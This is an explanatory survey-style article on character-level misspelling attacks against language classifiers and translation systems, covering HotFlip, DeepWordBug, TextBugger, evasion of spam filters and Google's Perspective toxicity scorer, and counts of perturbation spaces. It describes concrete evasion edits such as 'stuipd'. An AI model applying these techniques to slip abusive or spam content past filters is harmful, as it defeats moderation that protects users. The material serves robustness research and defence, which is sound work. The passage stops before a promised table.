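# Character-level typo robustness in language processing: misspelling attacks, defences and the size of the perturbation space

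## Character edits, word substitutions and how a model reads text

Typo robustness is the ability of a language-processing system to keep giving the right answer when a few characters of its input change. People can usually tell what a misspelled text means, often without noticing the error, but software frequently cannot. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) give the example of a line from a film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". A sentiment classifier, a program that sorts text into favourable and unfavourable, labels the line positive. Changing "beautiful" to "beuatiful" makes the label negative. Dropping the "o" from "downbeat" instead has the same effect.

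Spammers have used the trick for decades, misspelling words just enough to get past a filter while keeping the message readable. Most misspellings are accidental, though. In the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) find that researchers use "noise", "typo" and "spelling mistake" for much the same thing. They separate intentional misspellings from unintentional ones, and natural misspellings, which occur in real text, from synthetic ones, which a program generates. The typo that flipped the film review's classification is synthetic, and it stands in for an intentional misspelling that a spammer might make.

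### The four edits and how to count them

A character edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, or swaps two adjacent ones. Pruthi and colleagues allow all four edits, but a replacement must come from a neighbouring key on a QWERTY keyboard. They do not change the first or last letter of a word, and they leave alone words of fewer than four letters and stopwords, which are very common words such as "the".

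The usual measure of how far a misspelling is from the original word is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Hello", which is at distance 1 from "Helo" (one deletion) and "Hallo" (one replacement), and at distance 2 from "Haloo" (two replacements). The distance can be computed letter by letter. If the first letters of the two strings match, the distance is the same as the distance between the rest of the strings. If they differ, it is one more than the smallest distance that remains after deleting, inserting or replacing a letter there. Once one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other.

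Levenshtein distance does not count a swap of two adjacent characters as a single operation, so "beuatiful" is at distance 2 from "beautiful" even though one swap separates them. Two studies that each allow "one change" may therefore be testing different sets of texts.

### What the model receives

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program must first split the text into units and look up each one in a fixed list. The effect of a typo depends on which units the program uses.

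A word-level model has one entry for each word in its vocabulary and a single symbol, UNK, for everything else. Most typos produce a string outside the vocabulary, so the model receives UNK, which indicates only that a word was there. Occasionally a typo produces another real word, as when "salt" becomes "slat", and the model then receives the wrong word with no sign of an error.

A character-level model takes the letters one by one. A misspelled word reaches it as a new letter sequence, most of which is unchanged.

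Subword models keep common words whole in their vocabulary and build rarer ones from pieces. Most of the early typo research attacked BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT splits a word by finding the longest vocabulary entry that matches its start, cutting that off, and repeating the process on the remainder. This works well for regular word forms. In an example from *Noisy Text Data* (2020), "communicates" becomes "communicate" plus "s". But the misspelling "natuee", for "nature", becomes "nat", "ue" and "e".

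Most language models today build their tokens by byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. The procedure starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats. To encode new text, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) applies the same merges in the same order. A correctly spelled word therefore always gets the same tokens, but a single wrong letter can block a merge and change the ones that follow. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that were single tokens and swapped two adjacent letters, deleted a letter or inserted one. The misspelled words broke into several tokens, because a tokenizer's vocabulary rarely contains misspellings.

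*Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) changes "inspire" to "inspird" in a review sentence. The table shows this misspelling under each format. BERT uses "##" to mark a piece that continues a word.

| Input format | What the model receives for "inspird" | What remains of "inspire" |
|---|---|---|
| Word | UNK | Its position in the sentence |
| Character | i, n, s, p, i, r, d | Six letters of seven |
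| Subword (BERT) | ins, ##pi, ##rd | Fragments that also occur in unrelated words |

Some typos break up a word less than this. Sun and colleagues note that "robustnesss", with an extra "s", still splits into "robust", "ness" and "s", and in their tests insertions harmed BERT least and keyboard slips harmed it most. The effect depends largely on whether the correct word is a single token. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is one token, but "asssembly" becomes "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is so rare that a model may have learned little about it. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, similarly found that tokenizers that keep whole words as tokens tended to be more vulnerable to such noise than those that cut text into smaller pieces, whose splits changed less.

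Pruthi and colleagues found that character and subword models cope worse with misspellings than word-level models, even though they keep part of the damaged word. A word-level model maps almost every misspelling of "beautiful" to the same UNK token, so the attacker in effect has only one way to change the word. A character or subword model treats each misspelling as a different input, so the attacker can keep trying until one works.

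### Typos compared with synonyms

The main alternative to a character edit is word substitution, which replaces a whole word with another, usually a synonym. Attack programs draw the candidates from a thesaurus, from words with similar numerical representations, or from a language model's predictions of what would fit the gap. The lists are short, with 48 or 50 candidates per word in three widely used attacks run for comparison in *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022).

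Each candidate is a correctly spelled word, so a spell-checker won't flag it. But substitution can change the text's meaning, because few synonyms are exact and the attack selects replacements that change the classifier's answer. Hou and colleagues checked their own attack, which already filtered out antonyms, by asking four annotators to label 100 altered film reviews as positive or negative. On average, the annotators gave only 43.5% of the reviews their original label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite the remaining 56.5% as the share of attacks that changed a sentence's meaning. Because there were only two labels, this figure also implies that the annotators agreed with the supposedly fooled classifier more often than not. The check was small and had no unaltered reviews as a baseline.

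Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found a milder effect in a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, which surveyed 378 people about the output of nine word-substitution attacks. Participants labelled 71.86% of the altered texts correctly, against 88.78% of the originals. Accuracy varied widely by attack. It was 55.4%, close to guessing, for two attacks, and did not differ significantly from accuracy on unaltered text for four others. Some substitution attacks therefore do preserve meaning, and an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without checking whether its altered texts kept theirs.

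A typo usually produces a non-word, but the reader can still tell which word was meant. Pruthi and colleagues had 50 attacked and misclassified reviews checked by hand, and 48 still carried their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. This sample is also small, but the difference from 43.5% is hard to attribute to chance.

Hurried readers miss many typos, although the standard objection to character attacks is that typos are conspicuous. Sun and colleagues gave ten people three seconds to read each of 100 sentences. With one typo per sentence, placed in a random word, the readers noticed an error in 20 sentences on average; with five typos, they noticed one in about 46. Noticing a typo also harms the attacker less than it might seem, because human writers make typos all the time. Readers often notice word substitutions too. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character attacks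 out of their study on the grounds that people spot them easily and spell-checkers can reverse them, but their participants marked 60.3% of the word-substitution texts as computer-altered.

### Measuring robustness

Suppose f is a classifier, x a text, y its correct label, and B(x) the perturbation space, meaning the set of all altered versions of x that an attacker is allowed to use. The original x normally belongs to the set as well. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, distinguish four measures:

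- Clean accuracy is the share of texts for which f(x) = y, with no alteration.
- Robust accuracy is the share for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x). A single harmful spelling anywhere in the set is enough to count the text as an error.
- Attack accuracy is the share for which f(a(x)) = y, where a(x) is the one altered text that a particular search procedure returns.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which some method proves that no x′ in B(x) causes an error.

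In symbols, robust accuracy is the average over texts of min 1[f(x′) = y], where the bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the minimum runs over all x′ in B(x). It is the quantity people want, and it is usually too expensive to compute, because B(x) is too large to search in full. The other two measures bracket it:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

Suppose a search for adversarial edits leaves a classifier correct on 60 of 100 texts. The 40 errors are real, but a better search might break some of the other 60, so 60% is an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy. If a proof method then certifies 25 of the texts, 25% is a lower bound, because the method may have failed on others that are in fact safe. The true robust accuracy lies between 25% and 60%, and publishing only the 60% figure does not show that a defence would survive the next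 attack.

For one edit, the attack that Pruthi and colleagues used tries every allowed change until one flips the prediction. For two edits, it searches greedily, keeping the single edit that most lowered the classifier's confidence and then trying every change to the remaining words. This takes much less computation than trying every pair, but it misses pairs of edits that do harm only in combination.

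Many papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct predictions that an attack turns into errors. If an attack reduces a model's accuracy from 90% to 45%, the success rate is 50%. A low success rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model.

All of this concerns worst-case accuracy, but someone who runs a search engine may care more about average accuracy under accidental typos. The two can differ widely. On film-review sentences, Sun and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy at 92.9% without typos. Accuracy fell to 86.1% with one typo in a randomly picked word, to 69.0% when the typo was in the word with the strongest influence on the model's error, and only to 91.7% when it was in the word with the weakest influence.

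Even the 86.1% probably overstates the harm of an accidental typo. The program chose the word at random, but then tried several misspellings of it and stopped if one changed the prediction. With ten typos placed this way, accuracy fell to 39.3%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, which random typos would be unlikely to cause.

### Why the first and last letters stay fixed

The rule that an attacker may edit only the inside of a word comes from research on reading. Pruthi and colleagues adopted it to keep the altered sentences comprehensible, and they cite two sources.

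The older is Rawlinson's (1976) doctoral thesis at Nottingham University, *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*. In some 16 experiments, people read text with letters shuffled, reversed or replaced by x's. In one condition, the first two and last two letters of each word stayed in place while the rest were scrambled. Rawlinson concluded that readers identify middle letters largely independently of their position, and that larger units of spelling matter only at the beginnings and endings of words.

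The other source is a 2003 web page by Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge. That September, a scrambled paragraph was circulating online with the claim that, according to research at "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy", only the first and last letters of a word matter. Davis knew of no such research at Cambridge and explained what was wrong with the claim. Some sentences scrambled by the same rule are very hard to read. For example, "magltheuansr" keeps the outer letters of "manslaughter" but is hard to recognise. The famous paragraph was easy to read because its short words barely changed, most of its scrambled letters stayed near their original positions, none of its scrambled words formed another word, and its content was predictable.

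Measurements of reading speed support Davis. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked the eye movements of thirty students reading sentences in which about 40% of the words had swapped letters. The students read normal text at 255 words a minute. Swaps inside words cut this to 227, swaps at the ends to 189, and swaps at the beginnings to 163. The students answered comprehension questions accurately, although half of them said they had not understood a few words. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, found that both young adults and people over 65 understood such text normally but read it more slowly, and that swapping outer letters slowed them more than swapping inner ones.

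So the rule has decent support, but nearly all of the evidence concerns swaps, while attackers also insert, delete and replace letters. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which replacing letters slowed reading much more than swapping them. Reading time doubled when the new inner letters looked like the old ones ("pncblem" for "problem") and tripled when they did not ("prkylem"). An attack that changes only one or two letters in a whole sentence is much milder, and a reader will probably still understand the text.

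An attacker may have no reason to obey the rule. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that it protects the meaning of each word, but a sentence can keep its meaning even if it loses a word.

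## How many misspellings a word and a sentence allow

Small changes to the attacker's rules greatly affect the size of the perturbation space. Jones and colleagues let the attacker misspell every word in a sentence, but with only one character edit per word. The edit can be any of the four kinds and use any lowercase letter, but it must leave the word's first and last letters unchanged. "The movie was miserable" can become "thae mvie wis misreable" through an insertion, a deletion, a substitution and a swap. It cannot become "th movie as miserable", because that removes the last letter of "the" and the first letter of "was".

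### Counting the versions of one word

Take a word of n letters, where n is at least three, and suppose that no two adjacent inner letters are equal.

- **Insertions:** The word has n − 1 gaps between its letters, and any of 26 letters can go into each, which makes 26(n − 1) possible insertions. Some of them produce the same string. Adding an "o" before the "o" in "movie" gives "moovie", and so does adding it after. Each of the n − 2 inner letters causes one such duplicate, which leaves 26(n − 1) − (n − 2) distinct strings.
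- **Replacements:** Each of the n − 2 inner letters can become any of 25 others, which gives 25(n − 2).
- **Deletions:** Removing one inner letter gives n − 2 strings.
- **Swaps:** The inner letters form n − 3 adjacent pairs.

No string appears under two headings. Insertions and deletions change the word's length, and a swap alters two positions where a replacement alters one. Adding the unchanged word gives

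[26(n − 1) − (n − 2)] + 25(n − 2) + (n − 2) + (n − 3) + 1 = 52n − 78.

Double letters lower the total slightly. Bar-Lev, Etzion and Yaakobi (2022), in *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter*, restate Levenshtein's result that the number of distinct strings insertions can produce depends only on the length of the word and the size of the alphabet, whereas the number deletions can produce depends on the word's runs of equal letters. Deleting either "p" from "happy" gives "hapy", and swapping the two changes nothing, so "happy" has 180 versions rather than the 182 given by the formula. Each pair of equal neighbouring letters inside a word lowers the total by two.

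The example sentence has no such pairs, so the formula applies to all four of its words.

| Word | Insertions | Replacements | Deletions | Swaps | Unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 51 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| movie | 101 | 75 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 182 |
| was | 51 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| miserable | 201 | 175 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 390 |

Insertions and replacements make up 376 of the 389 misspellings of "miserable", because they require the attacker to choose a letter as well as a place in the word, while deletions and swaps require only a place. Each extra letter in a word therefore adds 25 insertions, 25 replacements, one deletion and one swap.

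Types of edit that allow more misspellings also tend to do more damage. When Pruthi and colleagues tried every allowed single edit on film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 64.1% with swaps, 59.2% with deletions, 54.3% with neighbouring-key replacements and 46.2% with insertions. The larger drop from insertions is probably due more to the number of possible insertions than to the harm each one does, since insertions harmed BERT least when Sun and colleagues tried only a few misspellings of each word.

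### From words to sentences

Whichever version of "the" the attacker picks, all 182 versions of "movie" are still available. The choices are independent, so the counts multiply:

78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320.

This is exactly the figure that Jones and colleagues give for the sentence. One more five-letter word would multiply it by 182 again.

Limiting the number of misspelled words cuts the total sharply. If the attacker may alter at most one of the four words, the sentence has 725 versions, including the original. A limit of two words allows 164,843 versions, and a limit of three allows 14,387,359.

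Jones and colleagues make the same comparison on SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences that people have labelled positive or negative. A sentence has about 5 million possible versions on average if the attacker may edit at most two words, as in the attacks of Pruthi and colleagues, and about 10^97 if the attacker may edit every word. Pruthi and colleagues' attacks probably had fewer than 5 million options, since their other rules were stricter.

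The published average of 10^97 versions per review is an arithmetic mean, and a few very long reviews dominate it. If the number of versions grew with length at the same rate as in the 23-character example sentence, a review of 106 characters, about the SST-2 average, would have around 10^40 versions, and one of 244 characters, about the longest, would have more than 10^90. A typical review therefore has far fewer versions than the published average, though still far more than a computer could list.

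### Compared with synonyms

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, counted both word substitutions and character edits on the same film reviews. They mainly present a way to prove robustness without listing every version of a text, but they also listed the versions where they could. They took synonyms for the word substitutions from a paraphrase database. The only character edits they allowed were replacements, and each letter had one possible substitute, taken from a neighbouring key. The table shows the largest perturbation space they found for any review in the test set.

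| Changes allowed | Word substitutions | Character replacements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 49 | 206 | 4 |
| Up to 2 | 674 | 21,116 | 31 |
| Up to 3 | 5,136 | 1,436,026 | 280 |

The character column follows from combinatorics. A review with 205 replaceable letters has 205 versions with one change, 20,910 with two and 1,414,910 with three, for a total of 1,436,026 including the original. This count assumes one alternative per letter and no insertions, deletions or swaps. A text has many more letters than words with usable synonyms, and only one synonym can fill a word's place at a time.

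Synonym spaces can also be large, because they grow exponentially with the length of the text if the attacker may replace every word. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed at most eight similar words for each word and filtered out those that fitted the context badly. IMDB film reviews, which are much longer than the SST sentences, still had a median of 10^31 versions and a maximum of 10^271.

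A fair comparison of synonym and typo attacks uses texts of the same length and the same limit on altered words. With eight synonyms for every word, a four-word sentence has 9^4 = 6,561 versions, compared with 431,842,320 for typos under the rules of Jones and colleagues. Both counts grow exponentially with text length, but each added word multiplies the synonym count by at most 9 and the typo count usually by 78 or more. Even attacks that consider 50 synonyms per word have fewer options for each word than there are misspellings of "the".

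### One edit anywhere in the text

Abad Rocamora and colleagues drop the protection of first and last letters and count edits over the whole text, spaces and punctuation included. To describe every possible edit in the same way, they place an empty slot before, between and after the characters. A text of length L then has 2L + 1 slots, L of them full and L + 1 empty. A single edit sets one slot to a character from the alphabet or to "empty". Filling an empty slot is an insertion, emptying a full one is a deletion, and changing a full one is a replacement. If the alphabet has A characters, the number of versions within Levenshtein distance 1 is therefore at most

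(A + 1)(2L + 1).

The formula gives an upper bound because different edits can produce the same text. For "hello" and a 26-letter alphabet, it gives 27 × 11 = 297. The exact number is 281, made up of the original, 151 insertions, 125 replacements and 4 deletions. The rules of Jones and colleagues allow only 180 versions of "hello", even with swaps included.

For SST-2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues report an average of 213.72 slots and an alphabet of 55 characters, so one edit gives an attacker up to about 12,000 candidate texts for an average review. Each further edit multiplies the bound by roughly the same factor, so two edits allow up to about 145 million. The two-edit bound is looser than the one-edit bound because making the same two edits in the opposite order usually gives the same text.

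### What an attacker or a defender can check

A classifier that processes a thousand versions a second would take five days to check every version of the four-word example. Huang and colleagues managed this kind of check for up to three replacements per film review, but not for four, which would have increased their largest space from 1.4 million versions to about 73 million. On news articles, which are longer, they had to stop at two replacements.

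Sampling is much cheaper, but it answers a different question. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, estimate the share of a perturbation space on which a classifier is right by testing random versions. To come within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ, they need

N > (1 / 2ε²) ln(2/δ)

versions. For an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, N is 738, whether the space holds a million texts or 10^97. But 738 correct answers cannot rule out a harmful version among the rest.

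Yang and colleagues found that the versions of a text that fool a model can be rare yet easy for an attack to find. On IMDB reviews, an attack that replaced 4.5 words on average fooled BERT more than 89.7% of the time. Yet in over 90% of the perturbation spaces they examined, BERT had a better than 90% chance of withstanding a random substitution. Their experiments used synonyms, so the percentages may not carry over to typos, but Sun and colleagues found the same gap between random and chosen edits when they tested typos.

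Training on random misspellings runs into a similar difficulty. Jones and colleagues added four randomly misspelled versions of each text to BERT's training data, a minute fraction of the possible misspellings. Training with such low coverage can still work, since neural networks routinely generalise from a few examples to many, but in this case BERT generalised poorly. Its average accuracy under attack across six language tasks rose only from 6.6% to 12.2%.

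The attack behind those figures was very limited. It went through the text word by word and kept the five most promising versions at each step. It tried four random misspellings of each short word and only deletions for long words, so it considered 7 of the 389 misspellings of "miserable". It still brought BERT down from 86.2% to 6.6%. The later attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues also narrows the search. It first estimates which slots matter most, then tries every character in only 20 of them.

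An attacker can succeed with a search that misses most of the harmful versions of a text, but a defender who uses the same search to measure robustness may overestimate it. Huang and colleagues trained a character-level classifier on altered texts found by HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose its replacements. The classifier's accuracy was 74.9% against HotFlip with up to three replacements, but its robust accuracy was 25.8% when they checked every version. For a word-level classifier under synonym attack, the corresponding figures were 76.8% and 74.6%. The classifiers differ in more than the size of their perturbation spaces, so size may not fully explain why the gap is larger for the character-level one.

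One of the texts that HotFlip failed to break was "you 've seen them a million times". It has 26 letters and 2,951 altered versions with up to three replacements. Changing only "seen" to "sern" turned the prediction from negative to positive.

### Different strings, same input

These figures count strings, but different strings can become the same input to a classifier. Suppose a word-level model's vocabulary contains the four words of "the movie was miserable" and none of their misspellings. Each word is then encoded as either itself or UNK, so the 431,842,320 strings reduce to 2^4 = 16 inputs. The real number is somewhat higher, because a few of the misspellings are words themselves, such as "toe" for "the" and "wars" for "was". The number stays at 431,842,320 for a character-level model and falls only slightly for a subword model.

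Pruthi and colleagues define a system's sensitivity as the number of distinct inputs divided by the number of perturbations tried. A defence can lower sensitivity without restricting the attacker. If an attacker may scramble the inner letters of "miserable", the word has 5,040 spellings. A program that keeps the first and last letters and sorts the others alphabetically turns all 5,040 into the same string. Single-letter typos are harder to merge, but Jones and colleagues gave similar words a shared code, which reduced every allowed version of a review to one input for 66% of the reviews in SST-2.

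## Noisy translation and the first typo attacks on classifiers, 2017 to 2018

### Spam filters and a toxicity scorer

Spammers were exploiting the size of the perturbation space long before researchers calculated it. *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (Lee and Ng, 2005) lists disguised words from real emails, such as "v1@gra", "r-efin-ance" and "mort gage". A filter can learn that "mort" and "gage" are signs of spam, but Lee and Ng thought no filter was likely to see every variant of every word. Their program instead worked out which words the sender had intended. It used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers an unseen sequence (here, the letters of dictionary words) from a visible one (the characters in the email). On 606 lines of spam, it recovered 796 of the 849 disguised words, or 93.8%. Their totals imply that it also got about 5% of the undisguised words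 wrong.

Altering words to evade a classifier still worked on neural networks. Perspective, a service from Google and its offshoot Jigsaw, gives comments a toxicity score from 0 to 100%. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine abusive phrases from the service's demonstration page and altered the offensive words by hand, doubling a letter, swapping two letters, or adding dots or spaces. The scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. "It's stupid and wrong" fell from 89% to 17% when "stupid" became "stuipd". Adding "not" to make "It's not stupid and wrong" lowered the score only to 83%, so the score probably depended more on particular words than on the sentence's meaning.

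Perspective handled random misspellings somewhat better, so an attacker had to try a few. But a misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, and they could collect the successful ones in a dictionary. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

### Translating misspelled text

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found that translation networks coped badly with typos. Some researchers had expected networks that read characters to handle typos well, and *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) had suggested that such networks might learn misspellings "naturally".

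They tested three systems that translated into English. Char2char read and wrote single characters, while Nematus used subword tokens from byte-pair encoding. The third system, charCNN, built a representation of each word from its letters with a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors, called filters, along the text. All three translated TED talks from German and Czech, and charCNN also translated talks from French.

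Belinkov and Bisk produced synthetic misspellings in four ways: swapping two inner letters of each word, scrambling all its inner letters, scrambling the whole word, or replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. For natural misspellings, they collected real errors from Wikipedia's edit histories and from texts by language learners. They then substituted a recorded error for every word that had one, which altered 40% to 51% of the words in the test texts.

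The table shows the results for German as BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation's on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Clean text | Swaps | Whole-word scrambles | Neighbouring keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

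The two character-level systems translated noisy text better than the subword system, but none of the three produced usable translations. Natural errors seem milder than swaps partly because they left 60% of the German words unchanged. A German speaker easily translated a German version of the scrambled "Cmabrigde" paragraph, while charCNN's translation mentioned crude oil and recycling.

Natural errors cut Google Translate's score on German from 38.7 to 18.6, and running Google's spell-checker first raised it only to 25.0. In Czech, the spell-checker lowered the score slightly. It often offered a long list of possible word forms, and Belinkov and Bisk always accepted the first suggestion.

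### Training on misspelled text

An obvious remedy is to include misspellings in the training data. Belinkov and Bisk trained new copies of charCNN on different kinds of noise and tested each copy on all of them. These are the BLEU scores for German:

| Training text | Clean text | Swaps | Whole-word scrambles | Neighbouring keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
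| Swaps | 32.7 | 34.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 13.4 |
| Scrambles | 33.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Neighbouring keys | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Scrambles and keys | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Scrambles, keys and natural | 31.3 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on noisy text almost eliminated the damage from the kind of noise it included, but usually did little against other kinds. Training on scrambles also protected against swaps, since a swap is a mild scramble, but training on swaps did not protect against whole-word scrambles. Training on synthetic noise never raised the score on natural errors by more than 1.6 points.

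The score of 34.6 for training on natural errors probably overstates the network's robustness. The German errors in the training and test texts came from the same list of 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, so the network had already seen many of the test misspellings.

Belinkov and Bisk also found that, after training on scrambled words, the network's filters gave nearly equal weight to every letter position, in effect averaging the letters and ignoring their order. Averaging helps with scrambled words but not with wrong letters. A network that they designed to average the letters scored 27.5 on German whether or not the words were scrambled, but only 3.3 when each word had a neighbouring-key error.

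Natural errors differed from the synthetic ones. In a sample of about 40 errors from the German list, 34% reflected pronunciation, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% left out a letter, which none of the four synthetic kinds did.

Noise training had transferred a little better to other kinds of noise in an easier task. In *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017) trained networks to label the grammatical form of English words. Noise reduced the accuracy of a character-level network from about 95% to about 80%, and training on the same noise brought it back above 90%. Training on letter swaps raised accuracy on scrambled words by about 10%, but slightly lowered it on words with randomly replaced letters.

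In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) showed that training on synthetic noise could help models handle natural errors if the noise included the right edits. They left 60% of the training words unaltered and divided the rest equally among deletions, insertions, replacements and swaps. On German text with natural errors in 39% of the words, this raised the BLEU score from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering about half of what the errors had taken off the score. The score on clean text fell by only 0.7. Deletions contributed most: without them, the score on the text with errors was 15.0.

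Noise training helped less when the text contained fewer errors. With natural errors in 2.4% of the German words, the network without noise training still scored 32.7, and noise training added only 0.2. Noise training also made little difference on Reddit posts, where unusual spellings are more often deliberate abbreviations than mistakes.

### HotFlip: choosing an edit from the gradient

Random noise shows how a system handles accidental errors, but an attacker can look for the most harmful edit. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to do this without trying every edit. The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the network.

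A character-level network can represent each character as a list of numbers, one for every character in its alphabet. The entry for the character that is present is 1, and the others are 0. Replacing a with b therefore changes the entry for a from 1 to 0 and the entry for b from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the network's loss J changes with each entry. The loss is a number that rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. For the character in position j of word i, the estimated increase in loss from replacing a with b is

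∂J/∂x_ij^(b) − ∂J/∂x_ij^(a),

where x_ij^(a) is the entry for a at that position.

One of the news stories they attacked described South Africa's Soweto township as "in a mood of optimism". The classifier correctly labelled it "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. Some invented gradients show how the formula could pick this edit. If the gradient at the last letter of "mood" is 0.2 for "d", 0.5 for "n" and 1.4 for "P", replacing "d" with "n" should raise the loss by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and replacing it with "P" should raise it by 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2, so the attacker picks "P". The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, which is 0.56 at 57%. Adding 1.2 gives 1.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 17%.

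The estimate is rough, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and a replacement changes two entries completely. But one forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement. In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, trying each one separately would take 13,800 forward passes.

HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of replacements. To turn "past" into "pas!t", it replaces "t" with "!" and the blank after the word with "t". A deletion is also a chain of replacements, which shifts the later letters to the left. HotFlip adds up the estimates across the chain and divides the total by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements. Without this division, an edit near the start of a long word could score highly only because it moves many letters.

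To combine several edits, HotFlip recalculates the gradient after each one and keeps the ten most promising sequences. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on AG's News, a set of news stories in four categories, with a network that built its word representations from letters. HotFlip could change up to 10% of a story's characters. It fooled the network on more than 90% of the stories, even when only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence counted. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it changed 4.2% of the characters on average. The edits barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.5% on the original stories and 85.7% on the altered ones. Huang and colleagues later checked every altered version of a text and found that HotFlip misses many that fool the network.

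Ebrahimi and colleagues also suggested that the network's weakness comes from how it represents misspellings. A character-level model calculates a new representation for a misspelled word instead of turning it into UNK, and this representation can end up close to that of an unrelated word. In their network, the nearest word to "loral", a misspelling of "local", was "moral", and the nearest to "taln", a misspelling of "talk", was "tall".

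### Attacks without gradients

Someone attacking an online service usually sees only its answers and confidence scores, so the attack is called black-box. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepWordBug, which estimates how much each word matters and then misspells the most important ones.

DeepWordBug can score a word by replacing it with UNK, the unknown-word token, and measuring how far the classifier's confidence falls. Another of its scores compares the classifier's output for the text from that word onward with its output for only the text after the word. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the score for "favorite" is the output for "favorite restaurant" minus the output for "restaurant". DeepWordBug then makes a random edit to each chosen word, for example changing "Artist"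 to "Arxist" or "Artst". The type of edit hardly matters against a word-level model, since almost all misspellings become UNK.

Gao and colleagues tested eight datasets, allowing up to 30 edits per text. With the most effective scoring method for each model, a word-level recurrent network lost 68% of its original accuracy on average, and a character-level convolutional network lost 48%. On AG's News, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3% for the word-level network and from 90.0% to 30.8% for the character-level network. When the program picked the words to edit at random, the word-level network's accuracy was still 89.3%.

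Thirty edits is a lot for AG's News, where the stories average 41 words. Pruthi and colleagues later greatly reduced BERT's accuracy with a single edit. The limit is more reasonable for the Enron collection of spam and ordinary emails, which average 190 words. The word-level network's accuracy on Enron fell from 96.4% to 25.8%, but this figure overstates the danger from spammers. About 70% of the UNK symbols, which stand for unknown words, were in spam, so the network had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of spam. The attack was therefore better at making ordinary email look like spam than at getting spam past the filter.

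Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) attacked commercial services with *TextBugger*. The program submits each sentence separately to find those that contribute most to the classification, then ranks the words in them by how much the confidence falls when each is removed. It tries five changes to each word and keeps the most damaging. Four are character edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, and replacing a letter with a neighbouring key or a lookalike, as in "fo0lish". The fifth substitutes another word, so TextBugger's success rates do not measure typos alone.

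On IMDB film reviews, TextBugger had a 100% success rate against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment classifiers, altering only 1.2% of the words for Amazon's and 5.7% for Microsoft's. People labelled 94.9% of a sample of altered texts correctly, compared with 95.5% of unaltered ones. The table gives the success rates for four services, with and without first running the text through Microsoft's spell-checker.

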